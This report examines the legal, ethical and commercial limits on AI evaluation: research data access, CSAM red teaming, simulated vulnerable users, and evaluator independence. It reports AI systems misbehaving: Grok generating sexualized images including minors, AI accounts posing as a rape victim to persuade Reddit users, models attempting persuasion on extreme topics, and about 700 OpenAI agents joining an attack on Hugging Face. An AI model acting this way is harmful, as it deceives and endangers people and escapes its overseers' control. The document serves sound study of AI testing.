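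A researcher who wants non-public data applies to a national regulator. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show she can keep the data secure. She must also explain why she needs the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. Her research must examine systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or children's health, or the platform's measures against those risks.

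If the regulator in the platform's home country approves the application, it requests the data from the platform. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed rules for this process took effect on October 29, 2025. They help university teams much more than hobbyists, who cannot apply on their own.

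For public data, no regulator has to vet researchers first. Platforms must give access to researchers who meet several of the same conditions, including those at nonprofits. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made getting this access too burdensome.

Article 40 does not expressly protect scraping, but the Commission has interpreted it in scrapers' favor. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including terms that prohibited eligible researchers from scraping or otherwise independently accessing public data. This interpretation helps researchers who meet the conditions and study risks in the EU. It might not have protected AlgorithmWatch's project, because a volunteer's Instagram feed can include posts from private accounts.

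### Pressure from the US government

The US government treated the fine as an attack on American companies. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced a policy of denying visas to foreign officials whom he held responsible for censoring Americans. Two weeks after the fine, he cited that policy's objectives to declare CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, deportable. Ahmed is British and a permanent resident of the United States.

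Four days later Rubio barred five people from the country. They were Ahmed, a former European commissioner, the head of the Global Disinformation Index, and two leaders of HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps targets of online abuse. Rubio said they had led efforts to "coerce American platforms" into suppressing American viewpoints. Ahmed is a campaigner as well as a researcher, because CCDH presses advertisers and platforms to act on its findings. US law generally protects both activities.

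The policy also reached less prominent people. The US District Court for the District of Columbia describes a December 2025 cable about H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire foreign workers. The cable told consular officers to look for applicants who had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety, and to seek grounds for refusing them.

CITR challenged the policy in court in March 2026. It said that some of its noncitizen members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking publicly or avoided conferences, that a few planned to leave the country, and that American members had lost collaborators as a result. These accounts came from CITR's own filings, but the court found them strong enough to justify suspending the policy on July 14 while the case continued. It concluded that the policy probably violated the First Amendment. The Knight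 First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) shows that CITR then asked the court to clarify the order, and that the two sides were still filing arguments in the fall.

A judge in New York dismissed Ahmed's separate lawsuit on September 8, according to *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026). She said he "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeals ruling left her without jurisdiction. She kept an order against his detention in place for five business days so he could appeal. CCDH asked her to extend that protection, according to its *We will not be silenced* (2026).

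Political pressure has also closed research programs. A House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was a form of censorship. The Observatory, which also faced private lawsuits, lost its funding and leadership and wound down in 2024. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American university research, began canceling grants for research on misinformation.

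### What applies to AI chatbots

Anyone can look at a public post on X, but a chatbot's answer normally goes to one user. Outsiders therefore cannot build a tool like CrowdTangle for ChatGPT. They can send their own prompts, which shows how the chatbot will respond but not how often real users get such responses.

Grok is a partial exception because it posts many of its images publicly on X, which allowed AI Forensics and CCDH to study what it produced for other people. If users had made the same images in private chats, a test like the Reuters reporters' could still have shown that Grok complied with such requests, but nobody outside the company could have estimated how many images it made.

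Researchers can also ask volunteers to donate their chatbot conversations, much as the NYU team collected ads. They would face the same contractual objection, since OpenAI's terms for individuals prohibit extracting output automatically. The privacy objection would be stronger than it was in 2021, because advertisers want people to see their ads, while a conversation might describe a friend's illness or include a colleague's email. AlgorithmWatch deleted other people's data after it reached the server. A chatbot study would be easier to defend if the software removed such data on the volunteer's computer and let the volunteer check the transcript before sending it.

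Researchers could also use Article 40, but only if the Commission has designated the chatbot service, or the platform or search engine that contains it, as very large. A vetted researcher could then ask for data about private conversations, with safeguards for the people in them.

The US visa policy could affect AI evaluators directly. A foreign researcher who tests whether chatbots repeat false election claims might well describe that work as "trust and safety", one of the terms in the December cable.

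## Tests that would create illegal sexual material

Tests for child sexual abuse material can produce output that is itself illegal, whereas most of the legal risks described so far come from the evaluator's methods, such as opening a fake account or getting around a filter. An evaluator who gets an image generator to produce this material has found a serious flaw, but may also have committed an offense by making and possessing the image. If the generator refuses, she learns only that it refused that time.

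In the United States, even prompting a model for illegal sexual images is risky. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, explained in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, that a person who does this is technically requesting the production of such images.

Turning a picture of a real, identifiable child into abuse material has been a US federal crime for about 30 years, and appeals courts have mostly found that the First Amendment does not protect it. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment does protect entirely virtual images unless they are obscene. As Pfefferkorn (2024) wrote in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, this means only some AI-generated material is legal speech. Testers can't rely on that distinction because they don't know what a model will produce until it does.

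British law is stricter. According to the UK Government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026, creating or possessing such images is illegal even if AI made them. An older defense, in *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc*, protects people who can prove they needed to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety tester could try to use this defense, but ministers evidently thought it was not enough. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from such testing or faced significant legal risk.

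The ban on possession also makes results hard to check, because an evaluator cannot lawfully keep the images as evidence or send them to another team to confirm the findings.

### What the Stanford interviews found

Pfefferkorn and her colleagues interviewed 52 people about AI-generated abuse material between June 2024 and February 2025. A main finding of Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* was that legal risk was hindering red teaming for such material at mainstream AI model developers. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that employees did not want to go to prison for doing their jobs, and that companies feared bad publicity as well as prosecution.

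The finding probably rests on a small number of interviews. *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) is based on interviews with 52 people, but only eight worked for online platforms, and not all of those platforms were AI companies. The others included academics, police officers, legislators and victims, and much of the study was about schools. The team found most participants through existing contacts or public contact details, and could not get interviews with firms that sell red teaming services, which might have known how much of this testing goes on. The study is good evidence that legal fear affects some developers, but it can't show how many tests they dropped.

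Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, also limits its red teaming. Thorn engineer David Rust-Smith told Mithani (2025) for *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the nonprofit would do more if it could. "But we don't," he said, because it is so uncertain which parts of the work are legally risky. Thorn relies on partners authorized to store and review abuse material, and its engineers have to wait for the partners' feedback.

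Some developers do test their own models for this. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how. Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, agreed in 2024 to follow safety principles from Thorn that call for this kind of red teaming. Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* relies on the companies' own reports, which Thorn has not audited, so outsiders have little way to tell how thorough the testing is.

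### What lawful substitutes can show

Most companies have had to use proxy tests, which are lawful or harmless tests that an evaluator runs in place of the forbidden one. UK AISI calls these "indirect and imperfect methods".

One kind of proxy test checks for component concepts. Thorn reasons that a model that can depict both children and nude adults can combine the two. An evaluator who finds both abilities has good reason to treat the model as dangerous, although the model's filters might still stop a user from getting an image that combines them.

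If one of the abilities seems to be missing, the evaluator can be less confident that the model is safe. A team including Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children. In preliminary results, the model could still draw a child wearing glasses. That combination is harmless, but the result suggests that partial filtering may not prevent harmful ones.

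The same result limits what an evaluator can learn by checking the training data. A clean scan is evidence only that the model did not learn from abuse images the scanner can recognize. In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues point out that it is hard to guarantee the removal of every abuse image, because detection tools are imperfect and datasets are enormous. Even if every one were removed, the model might still produce such images by combining what it learned from lawful pictures.

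Evaluators can also test the filters that block requests or scan finished images. A developer can run a request filter without connecting it to the image generator, so a missed request produces nothing illegal. Outsiders usually cannot run the filter separately. A filter that passes can catch requests like those in the test, but Kale and colleagues warn that these may not resemble what offenders write. Most organizations have no access to real examples, and no public benchmark exists.

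All of these proxies share a problem, which is that nobody can easily measure how often they are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of models can produce abuse material, and that a proxy test wrongly flags 10% of the models that can't. If the test catches 80% of the capable models, the chance that a model which passes is nevertheless capable is

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%.

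If the test catches only 30% of them, the chance is about 16%, which is not much better than before the test. To find out which figure is more accurate, someone would have to compare the proxy's results with those of the illegal test.

A pass also applies only to the version of the model that the evaluator tested. Kale and colleagues report that offenders use their own computers to train open models further on abuse images. UK AISI accepts that checking base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse.

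### Grok and counting harm after release

In late December 2025, many users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had also published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently breaking its own usage policy. X promised on January 3 to act against illegal content, but on January 9 it only restricted the feature to paying subscribers, according to an opinion article published by ArcaMax.

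Reuters journalists watched public posts on X for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis. Grok complied with about one in five.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had produced, then scaled up the results to reach its widely cited estimate of three million sexualized images in 11 days. Its estimate of 23,000 images depicting children comes from only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

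Reuters counted one kind of request during one short period, while the Center counted sexualized images of every kind. At the rate Reuters saw, Grok would have made about 32,000 images in 11 days, roughly a hundredth of the Center's figure. The Center's category includes far more than illegal images. An op-ed posted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society acknowledged that many of Grok's images might not be illegal.

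A test before release could have shown that Grok would comply, though it could not have predicted the scale. It would have produced only a few images, which the testers could delete. The later counts came only after Grok had made the images. This delay matters especially for child sexual abuse material. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt argue in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the harm is done as soon as someone creates it, even if nobody shares it.

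When images are not public, outsiders must rely on reports of abuse, which are harder to interpret. US companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children on a form with a "Generative AI" checkbox, but Pfefferkorn found that companies mean different things when they tick it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, judged that 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 showed realistic child sexual abuse, according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026). That total covers only what its analysts saw and does not show which models need fixing.

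Newser reported that Pfefferkorn cited the Grok episode when she called on Congress to protect people who test for abuse material. But legal fear probably doesn't explain much of the failure at xAI. The company could have found the basic problem by asking Grok to edit pictures of consenting adults, as the Reuters reporters did in January. Months earlier, workers who trained Grok had also told Business Insider that they had seen many users request abuse material. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, supports Pfefferkorn's view of the law but expresses doubt that xAI was very interested in making its model safer.

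### Britain's testing defense

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on April 29, could give authorized testers a defense to certain crimes. Section 111 lets a government minister, the Secretary of State, create that defense through regulations. To qualify, testers must be investigating whether someone built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or testing whether it can be used that way.

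The crimes listed in Section 112 include making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating fake intimate images of adults without their consent. They also include possessing written guidance on abusing children, so the defense could apply to tests of chatbots as well as image generators.

The Act does not limit authorization to particular kinds of organization. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* adds that the minister could authorize someone inside a government department. A university team could presumably apply, but none of these documents guarantees approval, and UK AISI expects the government to authorize only a small number of organizations.

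Section 111 took effect on June 29, 2026, but it does not protect anyone until the minister makes the regulations and both houses of Parliament approve them. The government does not appear to have made them yet. If it hasn't, British testers still have only the older crime-prevention defense.

Under the regulations, authorized testers may have to meet conditions and pay fees, and breaking the conditions may be a crime punishable by a fine. UK AISI is helping the Home Office design safeguards to stop material from leaking and to protect researchers' wellbeing. It is not yet clear whether authorized testers will be free to publish their results.

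Testing will also be voluntary. The child protection charity NSPCC welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The defense helps a developer that wants to test but is afraid to, though a developer that would rather not know the results can still skip testing.

### Arkansas, Congress and the case for narrow protection

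Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing child sexual abuse material. Mithani notes that such state exceptions do not protect anyone from federal law, which is stricter. An evaluator who follows Arkansas's rules could therefore still face federal charges.

When Mithani wrote in September 2025, companies and researchers who run these tests had no federal protection. Pfefferkorn preferred a short, narrow law. Alternatively, the Justice Department could promise not to prosecute testers, as it did for security researchers in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though covering the whole industry that way would be hard. In January 2026, Pfefferkorn was still asking Congress for a safe harbor. She had met resistance from people on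 Capitol Hill who thought protecting testers would help big technology companies that deserved punishment.

There are better reasons to be wary of a broad exemption. People who want abuse material could pose as safety researchers, and a court might struggle to tell them from real ones. The tests can also do harm. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes how synthetic images can revictimize known survivors of abuse. A test could produce such images even if the tester means well. Kale and colleagues add that reviewing such material can traumatize people.

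Pfefferkorn would address the impostor problem by protecting only a company's employees and people under contract with it. This would make the exemption much harder to abuse, but nobody could test a company's model without the company's agreement. Independent evaluators like the McGill team would therefore still have to leave this category out.

The British approach is better for independent testing because the minister can authorize a charity that has no contract with the developer. But the defense covers only the listed crimes, so a developer could still close the charity's account for breaking its terms of service. A charity testing a hosted model might therefore still need the developer's cooperation.

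## Ethical limits on human subjects and dangerous knowledge

Some tests would be wrong to run even if they carried no legal risk. For example, an evaluator could test whether a chatbot encourages suicide by giving it to suicidal people and watching what happens, but almost all evaluators would refuse, and they should. They still need to know how chatbots treat suicidal people, so they look for substitutes for such tests.

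### What an ethics board asks

Universities and hospitals usually send studies of people to an ethics board, which American universities call an institutional review board. Participants normally have to know what they are agreeing to, including the risks, and be free to stop.

Ethics boards sometimes let researchers study people without their consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst gives her conditions for agreeing to this. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the answer should be valuable enough to justify waiving consent. The researchers should tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. A study inside a community, such as a school, also needs permission from whoever is in charge there.

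Testing a possibly dangerous chatbot on suicidal teenagers fails the first check. Consent would not solve the problem, because someone in a crisis or a delusion may be unable to weigh the risk. Researchers usually need a parent's permission to study a minor, and many teenagers who harm themselves do not want their parents to know.

### Simulated users in place of vulnerable people

Evaluators therefore often have a language model play the vulnerable person. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and GPT-5.6 Terra, which played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in scenarios written by clinicians. The failure rate on the study's safety criteria was 43.3%. It was 24.9% when the researchers told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and gave them instructions for protecting teenagers.

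At certain points the researchers copied a conversation and continued each copy differently, with the teenager accepting the chatbot's refusal in one and continuing to press in another. Without the added instructions, pressing raised failure rates on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by about 10 to 12 percentage points. Real teenagers could not provide this comparison because they cannot return to the same point in a conversation and reply differently.

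It is less clear whether real teenagers would get the same answers. Clinicians rated Terra's simulated teenagers "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five, but no adolescents checked the replies. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, cautions that there is no settled definition of realism for such simulations. Clinicians may be most familiar with how people talk in therapy sessions, and people talk to chatbots differently.

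Comparisons with data from real people are more worrying. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients, then compared them with real respondents who had the same total scores. The real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much. In simulated interviews where the models were told only how severe their depression was, nearly every patient seemed to have all eight main symptoms. On these patients, a tool that reported every symptom in everyone would have looked as accurate as one that based its report on their answers. Giving the models real symptom profiles from a general-population health survey restored half to two-thirds of the variation.

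Simulated users also converse differently from real people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomized study in which people used chatbots to work through medical scenarios. When the researchers repeated it with simulated users, the chatbots scored better, and those scores correlated only weakly with the results from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration.

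Some of the errors make chatbots look worse. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated shoppers overestimated how well AI agents did on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated shoppers were also worse stand-ins for speakers of African American English and Indian English than for other people. Neither of the last two studies concerned mental health, but an evaluator has little reason to expect a model to imitate a suicidal teenager better than it imitates a shopper.

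Simulations are better at finding failures than at measuring how common those failures are. If a chatbot gives a simulated teenager a suicide method, the failure is real, because a human could have typed the same words. A low failure rate is weaker evidence of safety, since real teenagers may hint at suicidal thoughts in ways the simulation didn't include.

Some researchers use records of harm that has already happened. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which had an ethics board's approval, studied conversations donated by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 such users to build 677 conversation histories and tested how newer models would continue them. This method uses real users' words, but it cannot show how those users would have reacted to the newer models' answers. People who never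 realized that a chatbot had misled them are also unlikely to donate their conversations.

None of these methods can show how a chatbot affects a vulnerable person over months. Researchers would have to study that by following people who already use chatbots, without assigning anyone to a dangerous one.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to test persuasion directly on users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The original poster can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, so the researchers had a ready measure of persuasion.

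*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the system wrote 16 replies to each post and a language model chose the best one. Some replies were generic, and some came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. Others used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from their past posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the prompt for this step falsely said the users had given informed consent.

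The Decoder reported 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, about one delta for every 13 comments. The researchers found their AI three to six times as persuasive as humans, according to Horizons.

In April 2025, the moderators of a Reddit forum told its members that researchers had run an experiment there using AI-generated posts. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

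Their defense covers only some of Hurst's questions. She thought the invented trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admitted she might not have foreseen it as a board member. The researchers also never asked the moderators for permission, which she would have required. Forum members also objected on scientific grounds that the researchers could not be sure the accounts they persuaded belonged to people.

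The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The moderators also complained that the researchers had later changed the design without returning to the committee, according to a copy of their statement in the AI Incident Database. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, so responsibility lay with the researchers.

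Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the researchers apologized and decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

Later researchers have studied the experiment without repeating it. Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release, and found that the AI took on an identity, such as a race or a profession, in 43% of them and appealed to first-hand experience in 65%. But the release does not show which model or method produced each comment, so nobody can use it to check whether personal targeting worked.

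Other studies of persuasion ask for consent. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew they were talking to an AI and that its information might be wrong, and the researchers corrected the false claims before participants left. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants agreed to take part but learned only afterwards that they had talked to an AI. A review board approved that study, so ethical review does not rule out all deception. Neither design shows how people respond when they are not expecting an experiment, which the Zurich team could observe.

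### Scoring the attempt to persuade

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, avoids human targets altogether. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduced a test in which a model is prompted to argue for 600 statements, on topics from harmless preferences to joining a terrorist group. A second model plays a person who starts out doubtful, and a third judges whether the latest message apparently aims to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. Such a message counts as an attempt to persuade whether or not it works.

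The simulated person's realism matters less here than in mental health tests, because the score does not depend on whether that person changes their mind. The results can still depend on the model's settings. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of clearly harmful topics with its reasoning set to low and about 25% with it set to high. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at either setting. Newer models have since replaced all three.

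The test cannot show how many people a model would persuade. If *N* people each have one conversation, the expected number is

*N* × *a* × *s*,

where *a* is the probability that the model tries and *s* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Suppose that one model tries 90% of the time and succeeds in 0.1% of its attempts, while another tries 10% of the time and succeeds in 2%. Over 100,000 conversations, the first persuades 90 people and the second persuades 200. A ranking by attempts alone would put them in the wrong order.

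Kowal and colleagues accept that nobody can ethically measure *s* for subjects like terrorism. Researchers can measure it on milder subjects with consenting participants, but briefly believing a conspiracy theory is very different from joining a terrorist group. The attempt rate is still useful to developers, who can reduce it without knowing *s*.

### Dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and nuclear physics

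Tests of whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon can endanger people who have no part in the study. A question may reveal which step is difficult, and a correct answer may explain how to get past it. Evaluators therefore avoid some questions and keep others, along with their answers, private.

Evaluators can test for dangerous knowledge indirectly by asking about related knowledge that is safer to publish. *The WMDP Benchmark*, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), contains more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with sensitive material removed before release. Anyone can run the benchmark and check the results. But a model may do well on general questions and fail at the dangerous step, or the reverse. Choosing among four answers is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work.

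Evaluators can ask harder questions if they do not publish them. SecureBio, for example, has not released the full question set of its Virology Capabilities Test. Secrecy also keeps the answers out of models' training data, which makes later scores more trustworthy. But outsiders cannot check the answer key for mistakes or judge whether the questions measure anything dangerous. If one team reports 60% on its private questions and another reports 45% on different ones, readers cannot tell whether the models differ or only the questions do. And if the model runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to reveal the questions to the developer to run the test.

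Redacted results are even harder to use. Suppose a model answers 30 of 50 secret questions correctly, a score of 60% with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Publishing the score and margin would show readers that the result is imprecise without revealing anything about weapons. If evaluators report only that the model fell below a danger threshold, they hide this imprecision without improving safety.

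The law limits outside evaluators even more when the subject is nuclear weapons. The United States treats nuclear weapon design information as classified from the moment someone creates it, even outside the government. An evaluator without a security clearance can't look up the correct answers, and might not be allowed to share a correct answer from a chatbot. Government testers with clearance can do this work, but the public has to take their conclusions largely on trust.

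Evaluators also withhold material on less extreme subjects. Mock and colleagues published their scoring criteria, prompts and methods but held back the full scenarios and transcripts, some of which involve requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse. Other teams can repeat the approach with their own scenarios, but they can't check the original failure rates.

### Distress among testers

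Evaluations can also upset the people who read what the models write. The researchers behind *The Average Patient* warned the five graduate students who rated transcripts, all unpaid volunteers, that some patients would describe thoughts of death or self-harm, and told them they could stop at any time. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbots, let participants skip any scenario and had a moderator ready to help if they became upset. All the participants chose to read every scenario.

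Such precautions help in a small study, but it would still be unreasonable to ask people to read tens of thousands of disturbing conversations. Evaluators can have a language model do most of the reading, which also saves money. In the SAFE-Teen study, clinicians reviewed 30 conversations and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the rest. It agreed with the majority of clinicians in 91% of cases, but most of those cases concerned only whether a criterion applied. When it judged the chatbot's response, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sonnet 5.5 also refused to read the chatbots' reasoning, so the researchers had to use an older model for that part.

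Nobody seems to have counted the tests that evaluators dropped or shortened because the material was too upsetting. People may be reluctant to give this reason, since it can sound like weakness.

### Telling ethics from fear

An evaluator who declines a test because she fears a lawsuit may give an ethical reason instead. Ethics boards can also have mixed motives, because they usually belong to the institution that would face the lawsuit or bad publicity. The Zurich committee promised stricter reviews only after a public scandal. It had probably learned that its process failed to protect people, and it probably also wanted to spare the university another scandal.

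One way to separate the motives is to ask whether an evaluator would still refuse if no penalty were possible, which means setting every *p* in the earlier formula to zero. An evaluator would still refuse to try out a dangerous chatbot on suicidal teenagers, but someone who avoids jailbreaking only because she might lose her account would go ahead. Thorn's engineer said the nonprofit would do more red teaming for child abuse material if the law were clearer, so legal risk is at least part of why it holds back.

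It also helps to ask whether the refusal would stand if the test could hurt nobody but the penalty remained. If a board still rejected a study that used only simulated users, it would probably be worried about something other than participants.

Some objections to breaking a platform's rules would partly remain even if the platform could not enforce them. The Zurich committee told the researchers to follow Reddit's rules. If Reddit could not sue or ban anyone, a university lawyer would have less reason to care about those rules, but the forum's members would still have joined a community that banned AI comments. By contrast, a researcher who breaks a chatbot's terms of service while working alone does not deceive a community.

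People may answer these questions dishonestly, or may not know their own motives, so it is better to watch what they do when the penalties change. In Zurich, the university at first defended publication, saying the project had produced important insights and the risks were minimal. Within days, after the public outcry and Reddit's legal threat, the researchers decided not to publish. The experiment itself had not changed, which suggests that fear played a part. But the researchers had also heard from the people they deceived, and they said in their apology that they regretted the discomfort they had caused. A board could make such decisions easier to interpret by recording its ethical objections separately from its legal and reputational ones.

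## Reputation, funding and the wish to keep access

Evaluators may also hold back because they want to work with a developer again. METR's *Updates* lists seven publications about Anthropic's models or safety practices between October 2025 and November 2026, and most of that work needed Anthropic's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues described a pressure to avoid unwelcome findings, and repeated work like this creates it.

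Suppose each project with a developer is worth 10 to an evaluator and has an 80% chance of leading to another. She can expect 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4 more projects, worth 40 to her. If publishing an unflattering finding has a 10% chance of ending the relationship, she loses 0.1 × 40 = 4 on average by publishing it. She will publish a finding that is worth 20 to her but leave out one that is worth 3. If she never expected to work with the developer again, she would publish both. Unless retaliation is very likely, evaluators who want to keep access would therefore be expected to leave out mostly minor criticisms.

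METR has described something similar in its work on the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected some of its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

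METR stood by its conclusions, and a careful writer might cut a weak claim anyway. But outsiders cannot see the claims METR left out, so they have to trust its judgment that these were minor.

An outside review reassures people only if they believe the evaluator would report bad news, so a developer that punishes criticism also makes its own next review less convincing.

### Topic, contract and time

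A developer can influence an evaluation before it starts by limiting what it covers. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers learned at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they would examine. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response. Readers learned a lot about the agents but got no independent assessment of how well OpenAI handled the incident.

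Contracts can also limit what an evaluator does or publishes. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant non-public access under one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Published accounts rarely give enough detail to show how an evaluation was run or whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they probably know such contracts well, but their organizations would also benefit from better terms.

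Evaluators also keep information confidential. METR (2026) has six levels of confidentiality, which cover information such as its funding and its relationships with AI companies. When it works on an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer made it. These rules help protect access, but they also mean the public may never learn of an abandoned evaluation. In the February pilot, METR let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their information, so the public might never have known if a fifth company had joined and then left.

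Time limits can weaken a report even if no one edits it. The Hugging Face team planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After the researchers raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. METR thought the extra data greatly improved the report. OpenAI deserves some credit, but the improvement depended on its invitation.

### Review and redaction before publication

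METR's earlier agreements required it to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval. The four companies in the February pilot could decide what non-public information of theirs METR disclosed, but they could not veto the report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR mentioned redactions in that report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so it removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers. It has sometimes been more specific. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what the organization had redacted from its evaluation of GPT-5, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. Readers of such a list can see what kind of evidence is missing, but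 they still have to trust METR about its importance.

Company feedback does not always remove criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR published its original review beside an updated version that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended reading the original.

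### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR more access after that review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The evaluators held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

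METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

METR's agreement with Anthropic let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and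 could not discuss.

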